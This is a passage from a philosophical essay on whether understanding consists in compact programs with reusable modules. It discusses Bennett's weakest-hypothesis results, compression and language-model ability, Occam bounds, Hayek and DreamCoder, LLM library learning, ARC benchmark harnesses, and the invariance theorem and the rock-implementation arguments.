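The definition also fits a common observation about how understanding differs from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can know it is raining just by opening her eyes, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop, whereas the things people try to understand seem more structured and interconnected. A kernel from which one can generate many facts has to use the connections between them. *Compressing Graphs* combines the two ideas by modeling the content of understanding as a graph, a network of connected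 items, that one can compress.

Wilkenfeld's account is more plausible than the identity claim partly because it is narrower. It explains what it takes to understand a subject, given information about that subject. A thinker who has such information already has states that are about something, and the account doesn't need to explain how those states got their content. Baum wants compactness to help explain that as well. One could therefore accept everything Wilkenfeld says about understanding and still agree with Harnad or Shea that content comes from something other than compactness.

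### Short hypotheses and weak ones

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) that learners should choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the examples, rather than prefer short ones. He measures a hypothesis's weakness by how many possible statements about the world contain it, so the weakest hypothesis commits the learner to the least. A short hypothesis isn't necessarily weak. For example, "all things are blue crabs" is short but rules out nearly everything.

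Bennett offers a proof that choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. Suppose N further decisions might turn out to be correct in new situations, and a hypothesis allows k of them. The correct decisions could be any subset of the N, which gives 2<sup>N</sup> possibilities, and the hypothesis allows every correct decision in 2<sup>k</sup> of them. Its chance of success is therefore 2<sup>k</sup>/2<sup>N</sup>. A hypothesis that allows eight decisions out of ten has a chance of 1 in 4, and one that allows five has a chance of 1 in 32.

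The count seems to overlook part of Bennett's own definition, under which a hypothesis is right only if it allows exactly the correct decisions. It also includes cases in which the hypothesis allows all the correct decisions and some wrong ones. Under the definition, each hypothesis matches exactly one set of correct decisions for any given set of situations, so the count should be the same for weak and strong hypotheses. The "no free lunch" theorem, which Keinath-Esmail and Louis discuss, would lead one to expect this, since it implies that no method of learning does better than guessing if every possible pattern is equally likely. In any case, Baum would reject the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, because he thinks the world has compact structure.

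Bennett's experiments don't depend on the proof. He used strings of eight bits, with four bits of input (enough for two numbers from 0 to 3) followed by four bits for their sum or product. There are 16 such strings for each operation. In each trial, a program saw some of the strings and found both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them, written in a logic with "not", "and" and "or". It then used each hypothesis to fill in a bit that Bennett had deleted from all 16 strings. A hypothesis counted as generalising only if it recovered the complete set of 16 with nothing extra. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, and reports these rates of success:

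| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Bennett sums this up by saying that the weakest hypothesis generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. The factor of 5 comes from comparing 5% with 1%, and the margin of error on the 1% includes zero. The factor of 1.1 could easily be chance. The results with 14 examples are much more convincing, since the differences there are far larger than the margins of error. (The abstract of his 2024 paper gives the same figures as a "110 - 500% improvement", but a rate that is 110% of another is an improvement of only 10%.)

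These results count against always choosing the shortest hypothesis, but they are weak evidence against Baum. With only 16 strings to account for, no hypothesis can be much shorter than the list of cases. The logic also had no way to define a part once and reuse it, so the experiments couldn't test whether reusing parts helps.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) tries to explain why short hypotheses usually generalise well if, as he holds, their shortness isn't the cause. He compares this to the fact that people picked up by ambulances are more likely to die than other people, but only because bad injuries lead to both. A hypothesis's length depends on the vocabulary used to express it, and a rich enough vocabulary could express every hypothesis in a single word. Real vocabularies are finite, and natural selection and human engineers both favour ones that are useful for many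 purposes. Bennett argues, without presenting new experiments, that such vocabularies will tend to have short expressions for weak hypotheses, so short hypotheses succeed because they are usually weak.

A forum post, *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, similarly criticizes a theoretical method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs. The post argues that this weighting depends on the syntax of a hypothesis, when people should care about its claims about the world.

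Baum could accept much of this. A reusable module is often weak in something like Bennett's sense. `wrap`, for example, places no constraint on what its input stands for. If Bennett is right, though, a program's compactness results from having such general parts, and a theory of meaning should refer to their generality rather than to the program's length.

### Compression and ability in language models

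Language models make it possible to compare compression with ability in practice, because predicting text and compressing it are nearly the same task. A model gives each possible next word a probability. A standard coding method can then store the actual next word in about 3 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/8, or about 1 bit if the model gave it 1/2. Better predictions therefore make smaller files, so the title of *Language Modeling Is Compression*, by Delétang and colleagues (2023), can be taken literally.

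*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared how many bits per character various models needed to encode a body of text with their scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, in a nearly linear relationship that Huang and colleagues call a "universal principle". The correlations were −0.881 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, −0.951 for the trivia questions of TriviaQA and −0.890 for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Differences in compression could account for roughly 78% to 90% of the variation in these scores.

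This is good evidence that models which predict text well also tend to answer questions well. It is much weaker evidence about compact programs, because the number of bits per character doesn't include the size of the model. A model that had stored the whole test text in its weights would be a lookup table, yet it would need almost no bits to reproduce the text. To measure description length in Baum's sense, we would have to add the bits for the model itself. Bennett's point about ambulances applies here too, since models with more training and better data will probably do better at both compression and tests.

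A later paper, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), questions whether the relationship between compression and programming ability is linear, and proposes a broader test that covers several programming languages and kinds of task. It measures compression on proprietary as well as open-source code, a sensible precaution because models are less likely to have seen proprietary code in training.

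Goldblum and colleagues, whose research Wilson (2025) discusses in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, found that larger language models have a stronger bias toward simple patterns, meaning they generate sequences with shorter descriptions. They also found that this bias contributes to good performance. But this is evidence about what the models produce, and a model could produce simple sequences without being a simple program.

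### Why large networks are not simple counterexamples

Neural networks can have far more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, than training examples. They can also memorise those examples. In a 2016 experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave images random labels, and networks of a kind that normally generalises well learned the labels perfectly. If compactness explains generalisation, it may seem puzzling that such large networks do well on new cases at all.

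Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, thinks the puzzle comes from measuring size in the wrong way. He uses a version of the Occam bound that allows for some mistakes on the training examples. Leaving out a small correction, and with d and m as before, it is

```
error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m)
```

where C is the number of bits in the trained model after compression. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. What matters is how small a file one could use to store the particular model that training produced.

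A million parameters at 32 bits each take 32 million bits. With 50,000 training examples and d = 0.01, the formula then guarantees only that the error is below about 1,500%, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%. For the formula to guarantee an error of at most 20%, a model that made no mistakes in training would have to fit into only about 5,800 bits. Researchers have since found similar but tighter bounds. Wilson reports one by Lotfi and colleagues for a model with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. With at least 95% probability, the model's error is at most 16.6%, whereas random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

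Wilson uses curve fitting to show how a flexible model can still favour simple solutions. A polynomial with many terms can pass through almost any set of points. If the fitting method penalises higher terms more heavily, it will still produce a straight line when the points lie on one, and use the higher terms only when the data require them. He calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that doesn't exclude the others. The same polynomial can fit pure noise, so neural networks are not the only models that can memorise random labels. Random labels have no short description, and a network that has memorised them won't compress well, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee in that case.

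Adding parameters can strengthen a network's bias toward simple solutions. Wilson reports that larger models can take up less memory after training and compression than smaller ones. This may be partly because simple solutions make up a greater share of the parameter settings that fit the data in a larger network. In one study he cites, researchers drew settings at random until they found one that fit the data, and the resulting networks did about as well on new cases as networks trained in the usual way. Why the share of simple solutions grows is still only partly understood.

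Large networks that generalise are therefore compatible with Baum's argument, and the bounds give some support to the link it draws between compactness and success on new cases. But the compact program in these results is a file that a researcher makes from the network, while the network itself runs with all its parameters. Baum's argument requires the system to contain the compact program, not just to have a short description. A small file also doesn't have to contain modules. It may be small because each parameter needs only a few digits, and a network that compressed well for that reason could generalise without any part that its other parts call.

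## Whether program search finds reusable modules

Baum argues that a learner's program would come to contain modules because evolution could search efficiently only by rearranging parts that already worked. If that holds for program search in general, a successful search should produce modules, and researchers have built several systems that test this.

### The cost of blind search

The simplest kind of program search tries every program in order of length. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs to test. The formula for adding modulo 113 is 72 bits long, and a computer that tested a billion programs every second would need about 150,000 years to try every program of that length. If the modulus had four digits, the formula would be one character longer and the search would take 38 million years.

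Modules help program search by shortening the program it has to find. If a program consists of d function calls, and each call can use any of b functions, there are roughly b<sup>d</sup> programs to try. Adding modules to the language increases b, which slows the search, but it can reduce d enough to more than make up for this.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a program that sorts a list of numbers. It takes 32 function calls in their starting language, but only five with a good library of extra functions. Suppose the starting language has 10 functions and the library adds 20 more. There are 10<sup>32</sup> programs with 32 calls to the original functions, but only 30<sup>5</sup>, or about 24 million, with five calls to the larger set. At a million programs a second, searching the first set takes about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> years and searching the second takes 24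 seconds. For the language they actually used, Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find the long version, while their system found the short one in under ten minutes.

This comparison leaves out the time it takes to find the library. A learner that had to find all 20 functions and the sorting program at once would save no time. It saves time only if it can find the functions one by one, which means each has to be useful on some task the learner can already almost solve. So the learner needs tasks that range from easy to hard, and a way to tell which parts of its programs contributed to a success.

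### An economy of small programs

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, used money to assign credit. Their system, Hayek, is a population of small programs called agents, each with some wealth. It starts from random code, and the agents compete in auctions for control of the world, which might be a puzzle or a table with blocks on it.

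In each auction, every agent works out what its program would do in the current situation and returns a number estimating what the resulting situation is worth. It bids that number, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, carries out its actions and collects any reward. It then receives the next winner's bid. Suppose agent A buys the world for 2, moves some blocks and sells the world to agent B for 5. B finishes the job and gets a reward of 8. Each agent makes a profit of 3, although only B received a reward.

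Agents that become rich enough create mutated copies of themselves, give the copies starting capital and take a share of their profits. Every agent pays a small tax on the instructions it executes, so slow programs cost more to run. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital.

The rules amount to a system of property rights. At any time, one agent owns the whole world. It can refuse to sell by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. When ownership does change, the seller receives everything the buyer pays. If agents also make only profitable deals, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the whole population earns from the world. Without these rules, an agent could get rich while making the system worse.

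To check this, Baum and Durdanovic broke the rules in some runs by picking each winner by lottery, with chances proportional to the bids, so an owner could lose the world to a lower bidder. Those runs never solved problems with more than six blocks. When a bug let agents create money, they evolved to exploit it instead of solving problems. When the tax was too high, the population collapsed into more or less random programs.

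### What Hayek learned about blocks

The main test was a version of Blocks World, a classic problem in artificial intelligence, with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template that the agents can't touch, and the other three contain the same blocks in random order. The agents have to rebuild the template on the second stack, moving one block at a time, and then declare that they have finished. They earn nothing unless the copy is perfect. With 200 blocks and three colours, there are about 10<sup>95</sup> possible templates, too many to store a solution for each.

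Some runs included a function called NumCorrect, which the researchers had written by hand. It counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy already match the template. Its presence makes a large difference to the results:

| System | Given NumCorrect? | Height of goal stacks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | No | 4 |
| Neural network | Yes | 8 |
| Hayek | Yes | 100 almost always, 200 nearly 90% of the time in the best run |
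| Hayek | No | About 50 |
| Hayek with a random-choice function | No | 20 |
| Hayek with winners picked by lottery | Yes | 6 at most |

Both systems in the well-known comparison of 200 blocks with 8 therefore had NumCorrect. The comparison slightly favours the neural network, because Baum and Durdanovic told the network when its stack was complete. It covers only systems that learn. By 1998, a planning program that was given the goal could stack 100 blocks in 11 minutes, though in an easier version of the problem where every block started on the table.

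Without NumCorrect, Hayek evolved an approximation that counts matching positions but doesn't check whether it has gone past the top of the template. To help it find the exact function, Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that runs one of two pieces of code at random, so evolution could try new code half the time while keeping the old. With this addition, Hayek consistently evolved NumCorrect. But computing it now took hundreds of instructions instead of one, which slowed learning by a factor of perhaps 100. After a week, the system could reliably handle only 20 blocks.

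The researchers also supplied functions for looking at, grabbing and dropping blocks, a language that ruled out senseless operations such as comparing a colour with a number, and a series of problems that got harder as Hayek improved. Hayek mostly learned a division of labour. A few "cleaner" agents remove wrong blocks from the copy. About a thousand "stackers" each shuffle the blocks in a different way and try to add correct ones. Their bids rise with NumCorrect, so the stacker that makes the most progress wins the auction. "Closers" declare the job finished.

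These agents are modules only in a loose sense. Each does a recognisable job in many problems, but no agent can call another, because the auction determines which one runs next. The language also had no way to name a piece of code so that all the agents could use it. The whole population shared only the concept that the researchers had written. When Hayek discovered NumCorrect, every agent that relied on it needed its own copy of the loop, like the calendar functions without `wrap`.

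The thousand stackers also look more like a large collection of tricks than a compact program. A person can write a short recursive procedure that solves the problem for stacks of any height. Hayek gets stuck when the next block it needs is under five or ten others and none of its agents has a sequence of moves to reach that block. But Baum and Durdanovic report that a later version, Hayek4, used a more powerful language and found a program that works for any height.

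### Where the search stopped

Hayek did less well on Rubik's cube, where it learned to unscramble about half of a randomly scrambled cube. In one set of runs, Baum and Durdanovic rewarded it for placing pieces correctly in a fixed order, and it learned to complete the first layer and two pieces of the second. They tried several languages and kinds of reward, but each time Hayek improved for a few days and then stopped.

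Baum and Durdanovic explain that as more of the Rubik's Cube is solved, it takes longer and longer sequences of turns to make progress without undoing earlier work. No part of such a sequence is useful by itself, so evolution has to find all of it at once, and the difficulty grows exponentially with its length. An economy can assign credit for useful parts only if they are small enough to find. One of the languages couldn't express the idea of a piece with several coloured faces, so the researchers wrote another with that idea built in.

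Some agents in Hayek could also write other agents, using patterns to find and replace bits of existing code. This is closer to reuse than simple mutation is. Hayek did 30% to 50% better with these agents than in a control run that replaced what they wrote with a mutation. But matching patterns took so much computing time that the simpler system did just as well overall.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives the approach with language models. Its agents all use the same fixed model and differ only in their prompts, the written instructions that the model receives. One prompt determines when an agent can bid and another what it does if it wins. As in Hayek, each winner pays the previous one, but an agent's bid stays fixed. A new agent's bid is set slightly above its rivals' so that it gets at least one chance to act. Rich agents produce variations on their own prompts,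 and new agents replace bankrupt ones.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a population of agents that could each write only short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. Its mean across runs was 43.9%, lower than the 51.9% that the same model scores alone without that restriction. The economy of agents did better in a test of designing computer hardware, where lower scores are better. It scored 39.3, and the same model working alone scored 43.1. In a test of reducing the cost of transferring data, its best result was 657, compared with 930 for OpenEvolve, a system in which a single coding agent improves a program by evolution.

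These experiments provide little evidence on whether an economy can discover modules that exploit structure in the world, because the language model could already do algebra before the first auction. For MATH, Qi and colleagues also started with agents in the roles of planner, executor and verifier, so the division of labour was partly in place too. The economy may be a good way to organise existing abilities. Hayek began with much less, so its smaller achievements are better evidence for Baum's view.

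### How DreamCoder builds a library

Unlike Hayek's agents, DreamCoder can turn a useful piece of code into a named function for later programs to call. This is known as library learning. The system repeats a cycle of three phases.

DreamCoder first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. A task is usually a few examples, such as lists of numbers and what the program should return for each. Next, it looks for code that the solutions share and adds the most useful pieces to its library. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need, so that the next search starts with likely programs. It trains the network on tasks it has solved and on "dreams", which are new tasks it generates by running random programs built from its library. The library reduces the number of calls d, and the network reduces the number of functions b worth trying at each call.

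DreamCoder chooses what goes into its library by trying to minimise the combined description length of the library and all the solutions rewritten to use it. By this measure, `wrap` was worth defining once two cycles could share it. Finding such functions is difficult because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. For example, one program may double every number in a list while another subtracts 1 from every number. Neither contains a function for doing something to every item, but both can be rewritten to use one. There are about 10<sup>14</sup> ways to rewrite them within the limits that Ellis and colleagues set. DreamCoder stores each shared part of these versions only once, so it can search them in minutes instead of centuries. The resulting function is `map`, which is standard in many programming languages.

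The sorting program shows how the library grows over several cycles. In outline, DreamCoder built it like this:

```
filter(test, xs):    keep the items of xs that pass the test
maximum(xs):         uses filter
nth_largest(n, xs):  uses maximum and filter
sort(xs):            nth_largest(1, xs), nth_largest(2, xs), ...
```

Each line solved its own tasks before a later line used it. When DreamCoder reached sorting, it only had to find the last step. These lines are modules in the programmer's sense, and nobody told DreamCoder to look for them.

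The library helped the system solve many more problems. Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", within ten minutes. After learning, it solved 79.6%. In another experiment, it received numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with arithmetic and general functions for handling lists. After eight cycles, it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. Along the way, it built functions for adding and multiplying vectors, and a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electric charge.

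Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts missing. One version stored whole solutions in the library instead of looking for what they had in common. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain. In drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, it solved nearly all of them, while no alternative solved more than 60%. Deeper libraries, in which functions call functions that call others, were also associated with solving more tasks.

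This is the best evidence for Baum's claim that a search that favours short programs finds reusable modules. It also gives some support to the weakest step in his argument, from reuse to real concepts, since physicists regard the inverse-square law as common to gravity and electric charge. But the physics tasks came from exam revision sheets, which people had already organised around such concepts. A learner that had to pick its own problems from the world would have no guarantee that the easy ones led to the hard ones. The shared law also has the same ambiguity as `month`, because nothing inside it determines whether a number stands for a mass or a charge.

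Brevity doesn't guarantee later usefulness either. DreamCoder compresses the solutions it already has, whereas *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies learners who have to form abstractions one task at a time without knowing what will come next. An abstraction that doesn't shorten any current solution can still be the right choice if the learner expects to need it later. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) presents a method for shortening collections of code by giving them a shared library, but acknowledges that compression may not coincide with reuse.

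### Libraries that go unused

Language models can write working code straight away, so several research groups tried library learning with them. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two such systems with reported improvements in mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are small results that might help in other proofs. TroVE writes Python programs to answer word problems and stores helper functions.

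LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas but gave only 1,233 of them to the part of the system that wrote the successful proofs. Exactly one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. TroVE finished with 15 functions after 3,201 questions. Two of them, a test for prime numbers and a test for perfect squares, contributed to correct answers to later questions a total of three times.

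A lemma might still help as a model for a similar one, even if the prover never copies it exactly. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran a version of LEGO-Prover that couldn't share anything between problems. It solved only one problem fewer than the original, but they could afford to try just 12 problems. When they prevented TroVE from reusing functions, its accuracy went up in three of the four subjects they tested.

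Two later papers examined where the reported improvements came from. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, ran LEGO-Prover with newer models and again found no direct reuse in the finished proofs. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler system without a library, or 14 times as much with one of the models. On one set of problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler system 23.1% when both had the same number of attempts. With the same amount of computing, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%.

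*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. TroVE's developers had reported 20% accuracy on MATH, compared with 12% for the same model without a library. When the model without a library got as many attempts as TroVE, it scored 24%. Correcting an error in how TroVE chose its final answers raised its score to 25%, but the one-point difference was not significant.

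So a system that stores functions hasn't necessarily learned modules, and someone has to count how often it uses those functions. Even if it rarely uses them, it can still reuse existing code, because its language model was trained on enormous amounts of code and Python comes with libraries for mathematics. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively suggest that the questions in MATH have little in common beyond what the standard libraries cover. New helper functions would then be as redundant as `wrap` is in a language with a remainder operator. DreamCoder, by contrast, had to learn `filter` because its starting language didn't include it.

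If the language model already contains the useful modules, researchers should look for them there rather than in the library. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) looks for reuse inside coding models, which is part of the study of trained networks.

Another possibility is that the stored functions are too specialised. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) argues mathematically that splitting a large tool into small functions increases expected reuse, because a new problem may need only one part of the tool. This is plausible, but it also shows why reuse alone is a poor measure of understanding. Reuse keeps rising as the pieces get smaller, and the most reused pieces are the basic instructions that every program contains.

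### Whether puzzles require program search

The ARC puzzles seem well suited to program search. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule is in effect a short program, and the pairs are examples of its inputs and outputs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that solvers need only basic ideas that children acquire early, such as objects and simple arithmetic, and that every puzzle follows a different logic. Answers to old puzzles are therefore little help with new ones.

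For a time, some of the best results came from explicit search. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman describes asking a language model to write Python functions for each puzzle. A program tested the functions on the example pairs and put the best ones into new prompts for the model to improve. The method solved 53.6% of the puzzles on a public leaderboard, where the previous record was 43%.

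The method tried up to 500 functions per puzzle. A blind search would have to try a vast number to find even a short program, so the method relied mostly on the language model to propose functions that were nearly right. The language model serves the same purpose as DreamCoder's neural network, but it learned from human code instead of from "dreams", the programs DreamCoder generates for its own training.

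The programs don't have to be in a programming language. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports that two later entrants both got percentage scores in the high 20s on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One had a model write Python, and the other, Berman again, had it write the rules in English. An English rule can work like a program if a language model follows it, but it isn't built from a fixed set of instructions and has no exact length.

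General models have since done far better without any outside search program. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. So solving these puzzles doesn't require anyone to build a separate program that generates and tests code. The model may still be searching in a looser sense, since it can propose a rule in its written reasoning, find that the rule fails on an example and try another.

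ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, build an internal model of how the game behaves and plan its moves (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score depends on whether a system succeeds and how efficiently it plays. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets only 1% for that level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. When the games came out in March 2026, people could solve all of them, and every leading model scored below 1%.

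Scores rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra got that score with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and scored 99.9% with a different harness. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, so these results aren't for its newest model.

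ARC Prize notes that one of the three winners of a first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 still has its model write code to play the games, while the other two have the model choose each action directly. The team that uses code found that its handmade tools hindered the model, which did better when it improvised.

### Why a score doesn't identify a structure

Astra's two scores differ because of what it can keep from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. At the same reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the other. Its weights, and any modules in them, were the same in both cases.

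Earlier models showed the same effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% when OpenAI used two additional settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings. A model can therefore score low because it keeps losing its notes, even if it has everything else it needs to work out the rules.

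High scores are ambiguous too. With a harness that people had designed for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the structure that exploited the first game was in the harness. The 97.1% is a bit like Hayek's success with NumCorrect, except that Hayek still did well without NumCorrect.

Training can have a similar effect that is harder to see. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, although nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. This would make sense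 if Opus 5 had learned many kinds of game without learning to build new ones from their parts, but two games are too few to be sure.

Even a perfectly fair score would measure only behaviour. New puzzles rule out a table of stored answers, which makes them a much better test than Block's one-hour conversation. But a program with a very large collection of separate strategies, one for each kind of puzzle, could choose exactly the same moves as a compact program with reusable modules.

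Reading what a model writes while it plays is more informative. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays along with the models' reasoning. It found that the models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked. Astra, by contrast, described games as sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking their state and planning moves. ARC Prize calls these descriptions "compact symbolic world models".

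If that is right, Astra writes short programs for new problems, which is very close to what Baum meant by understanding in his later definition. The rules also seem to exploit the game's structure, not just record it, because they help the model plan. But a written rule may summarise a decision that the network reached in some other way. One could test this by changing a rule in Astra's notes, for instance to say that a red block opens the door instead of a blue one. If Astra's next moves followed the altered rule, the notes would be partly determining its moves.

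## Whether a system has one module structure to identify with its meanings

Different programs can produce the same behaviour, so finding a system's modules requires looking inside it. Even then, it may not be clear which modules the system has, because a single physical process can be described as running many different programs. If meanings are modules, there has to be a fact about which program a system runs and how that program divides into modules.

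### Three versions of the calendar program

The calendar program computes hours, weekdays and months with a shared function, `wrap`, that brings a number back into the range of a cycle. The following program does the same job with a different shared module:

```
move(x, k, n):
    x = x + k
    while x >= n: x = x - n
    while x < 0: x = x + n
    return x

hour(h, k):    return move(h, k, 24)
weekday(d, k): return move(d, k, 7)
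month(m, k):   return move(m, k, 12)
```

In the original, each caller adds two numbers and passes the sum to `wrap`. Here the shared module also adds the numbers, so it computes the position a given number of steps around a cycle.

A third version keeps `wrap` and changes only the last line, so that the program works out months by way of hours:

```
month(m, k):   return wrap(hour(m, k), 12)
```

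This works because 24 is a multiple of 12. Six months after August is `wrap(hour(7, 6), 12)`, which is `wrap(13, 12)`. That gives 1, the number for February.

The three versions give the same answers for all inputs. Not counting spaces and line breaks, the original has 133 characters, the version with `move` has 140, and the version that goes through hours has 139. Baum doesn't insist on the shortest program, so he has no reason to prefer the original.

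It seems clear that the rewriting didn't change what "month" means. A company could replace one version with another, and its customers would have no reason to say that "February" now meant something else. Yet the module structure did change. If a programmer accidentally changes 24 to 23 in `hour`, only the hours go wrong in the original, but some of the months also go wrong in the third version, so that twelve months after December comes out as January.

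A defender of the identity claim could respond in two ways, neither of them attractive. She could say that meaning depends only on the answers that `hour`, `weekday` and `month` return, not on how the program divides the work. But a lookup table can return the same answers, so this removes the reason for caring about modules. She could instead say that the meanings changed slightly, in a way that nobody who uses the words could notice.

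As a compromise, a defender could say that small rearrangements, such as moving an addition from one function to another, preserve meaning, while replacing the program with a table doesn't. But the automatic procedure in McDermott's argument about Block's machine could turn a program into a table in small steps, so the defender has to say at which step the meanings disappear.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

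Description length might seem to offer a way to choose, since the original version is the shortest. But the ranking depends on the programming language. Suppose the language has no + sign, so that programmers have to write `plus(a, b)` instead:

| Version | Characters with + | Characters with plus(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with `wrap` | 133 | 157 |
| With `move` | 140 | 152 |
| Months by way of hours | 139 | 157 |

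The version with `move` is now the shortest, because it writes out the addition once for all three functions.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Call a language universal if it can express any computation. Let K<sub>A</sub>(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that prints some data x, and K<sub>B</sub>(x) the same for language B. If both languages are universal, there is a number c such that, for every x,

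```
|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c
```

This is because we can write an interpreter for B in language A. The interpreter followed by the shortest B program for x is an A program that prints x, so K<sub>A</sub>(x) is at most K<sub>B</sub>(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same reasoning works with the languages swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

When the data are long enough, c hardly matters. If the interpreters take up a megabyte, or 8 million bits, changing the language could move Baum's estimate for the genome's program from 80 million bits to anywhere between 72 and 88 million. His comparison with 10<sup>35</sup> creatures would still hold by a wide margin. But the calendar program has only about 1,000 bits, so the theorem's bound of 8 million bits is too loose to be useful there.

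Choosing between two sets of modules is harder, because the choice depends on the difference between their lengths rather than on their total length. Suppose one version of a program takes g bits fewer to describe than another in language A. Switching to language B could lengthen the first description by up to c bits and shorten the second by up to c bits, so the theorem guarantees the same ranking only if g is greater than 2c. Moving an addition across a module boundary changes the length by a few dozen bits, far fewer than 16 million.

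More data helps to choose between two versions of a program only when it widens the difference in their lengths. Sharing the loops in `wrap` saves about 25 characters for every further cycle, so with enough cycles the saving will exceed 2c. But in the language with a + sign, a call to `wrap` is exactly as long as a call to `move`, so those two versions will differ by seven characters however many cycles there are. So length can show that a program should share something, but not always exactly where the shared part begins.

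The theorem also concerns only the lengths of programs. Even if the shortest program for each possible set of data had exactly the same length in two languages, the programs in one could have quite different parts from those in the other.

### Whether a rock runs the calendar program

So far we have assumed that the program's text is available, but a brain or a rock comes without one. Because Baum has no theory of implementation, Barbu thinks Baum's account is open to arguments by Putnam (1988) and Searle (1990).

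Putnam's argument concerns finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and a rule for passing from one to the next. As Barbu summarises it, any open physical system implements any finite automaton if we may group physical states arbitrarily and count each group as one state of the automaton. For example, one automaton might step through the twelve months in order. A rock warming on a windowsill is in a slightly different physical state each minute, so we could label its state in the first minute "January", its state in the second "February", and so on, starting again in the thirteenth. "January" then stands for the rock's state in minute 1, 13 or 25, and under this labelling the rock goes through the months in the right order. Searle similarly argued that syntax depends on an observer, who could see a wall or a stomach as carrying out any computation.

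If they are right, the identity claim has a serious problem, because the rock would contain the calendar program and every other compact program.

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), arguing that a system implements a program only if it has the right causal structure, which includes what it would have done in other circumstances. A computer that has just worked out that February comes six months after August would have answered "November" if asked about three months. Nobody can put that question to the rock, which would have kept warming up in the same way. Chalmers also proposed using automata whose states have several components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. In the calendar program, for example, it should be possible to change the length of the cycle without changing the number of steps,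 and the answer should change accordingly.

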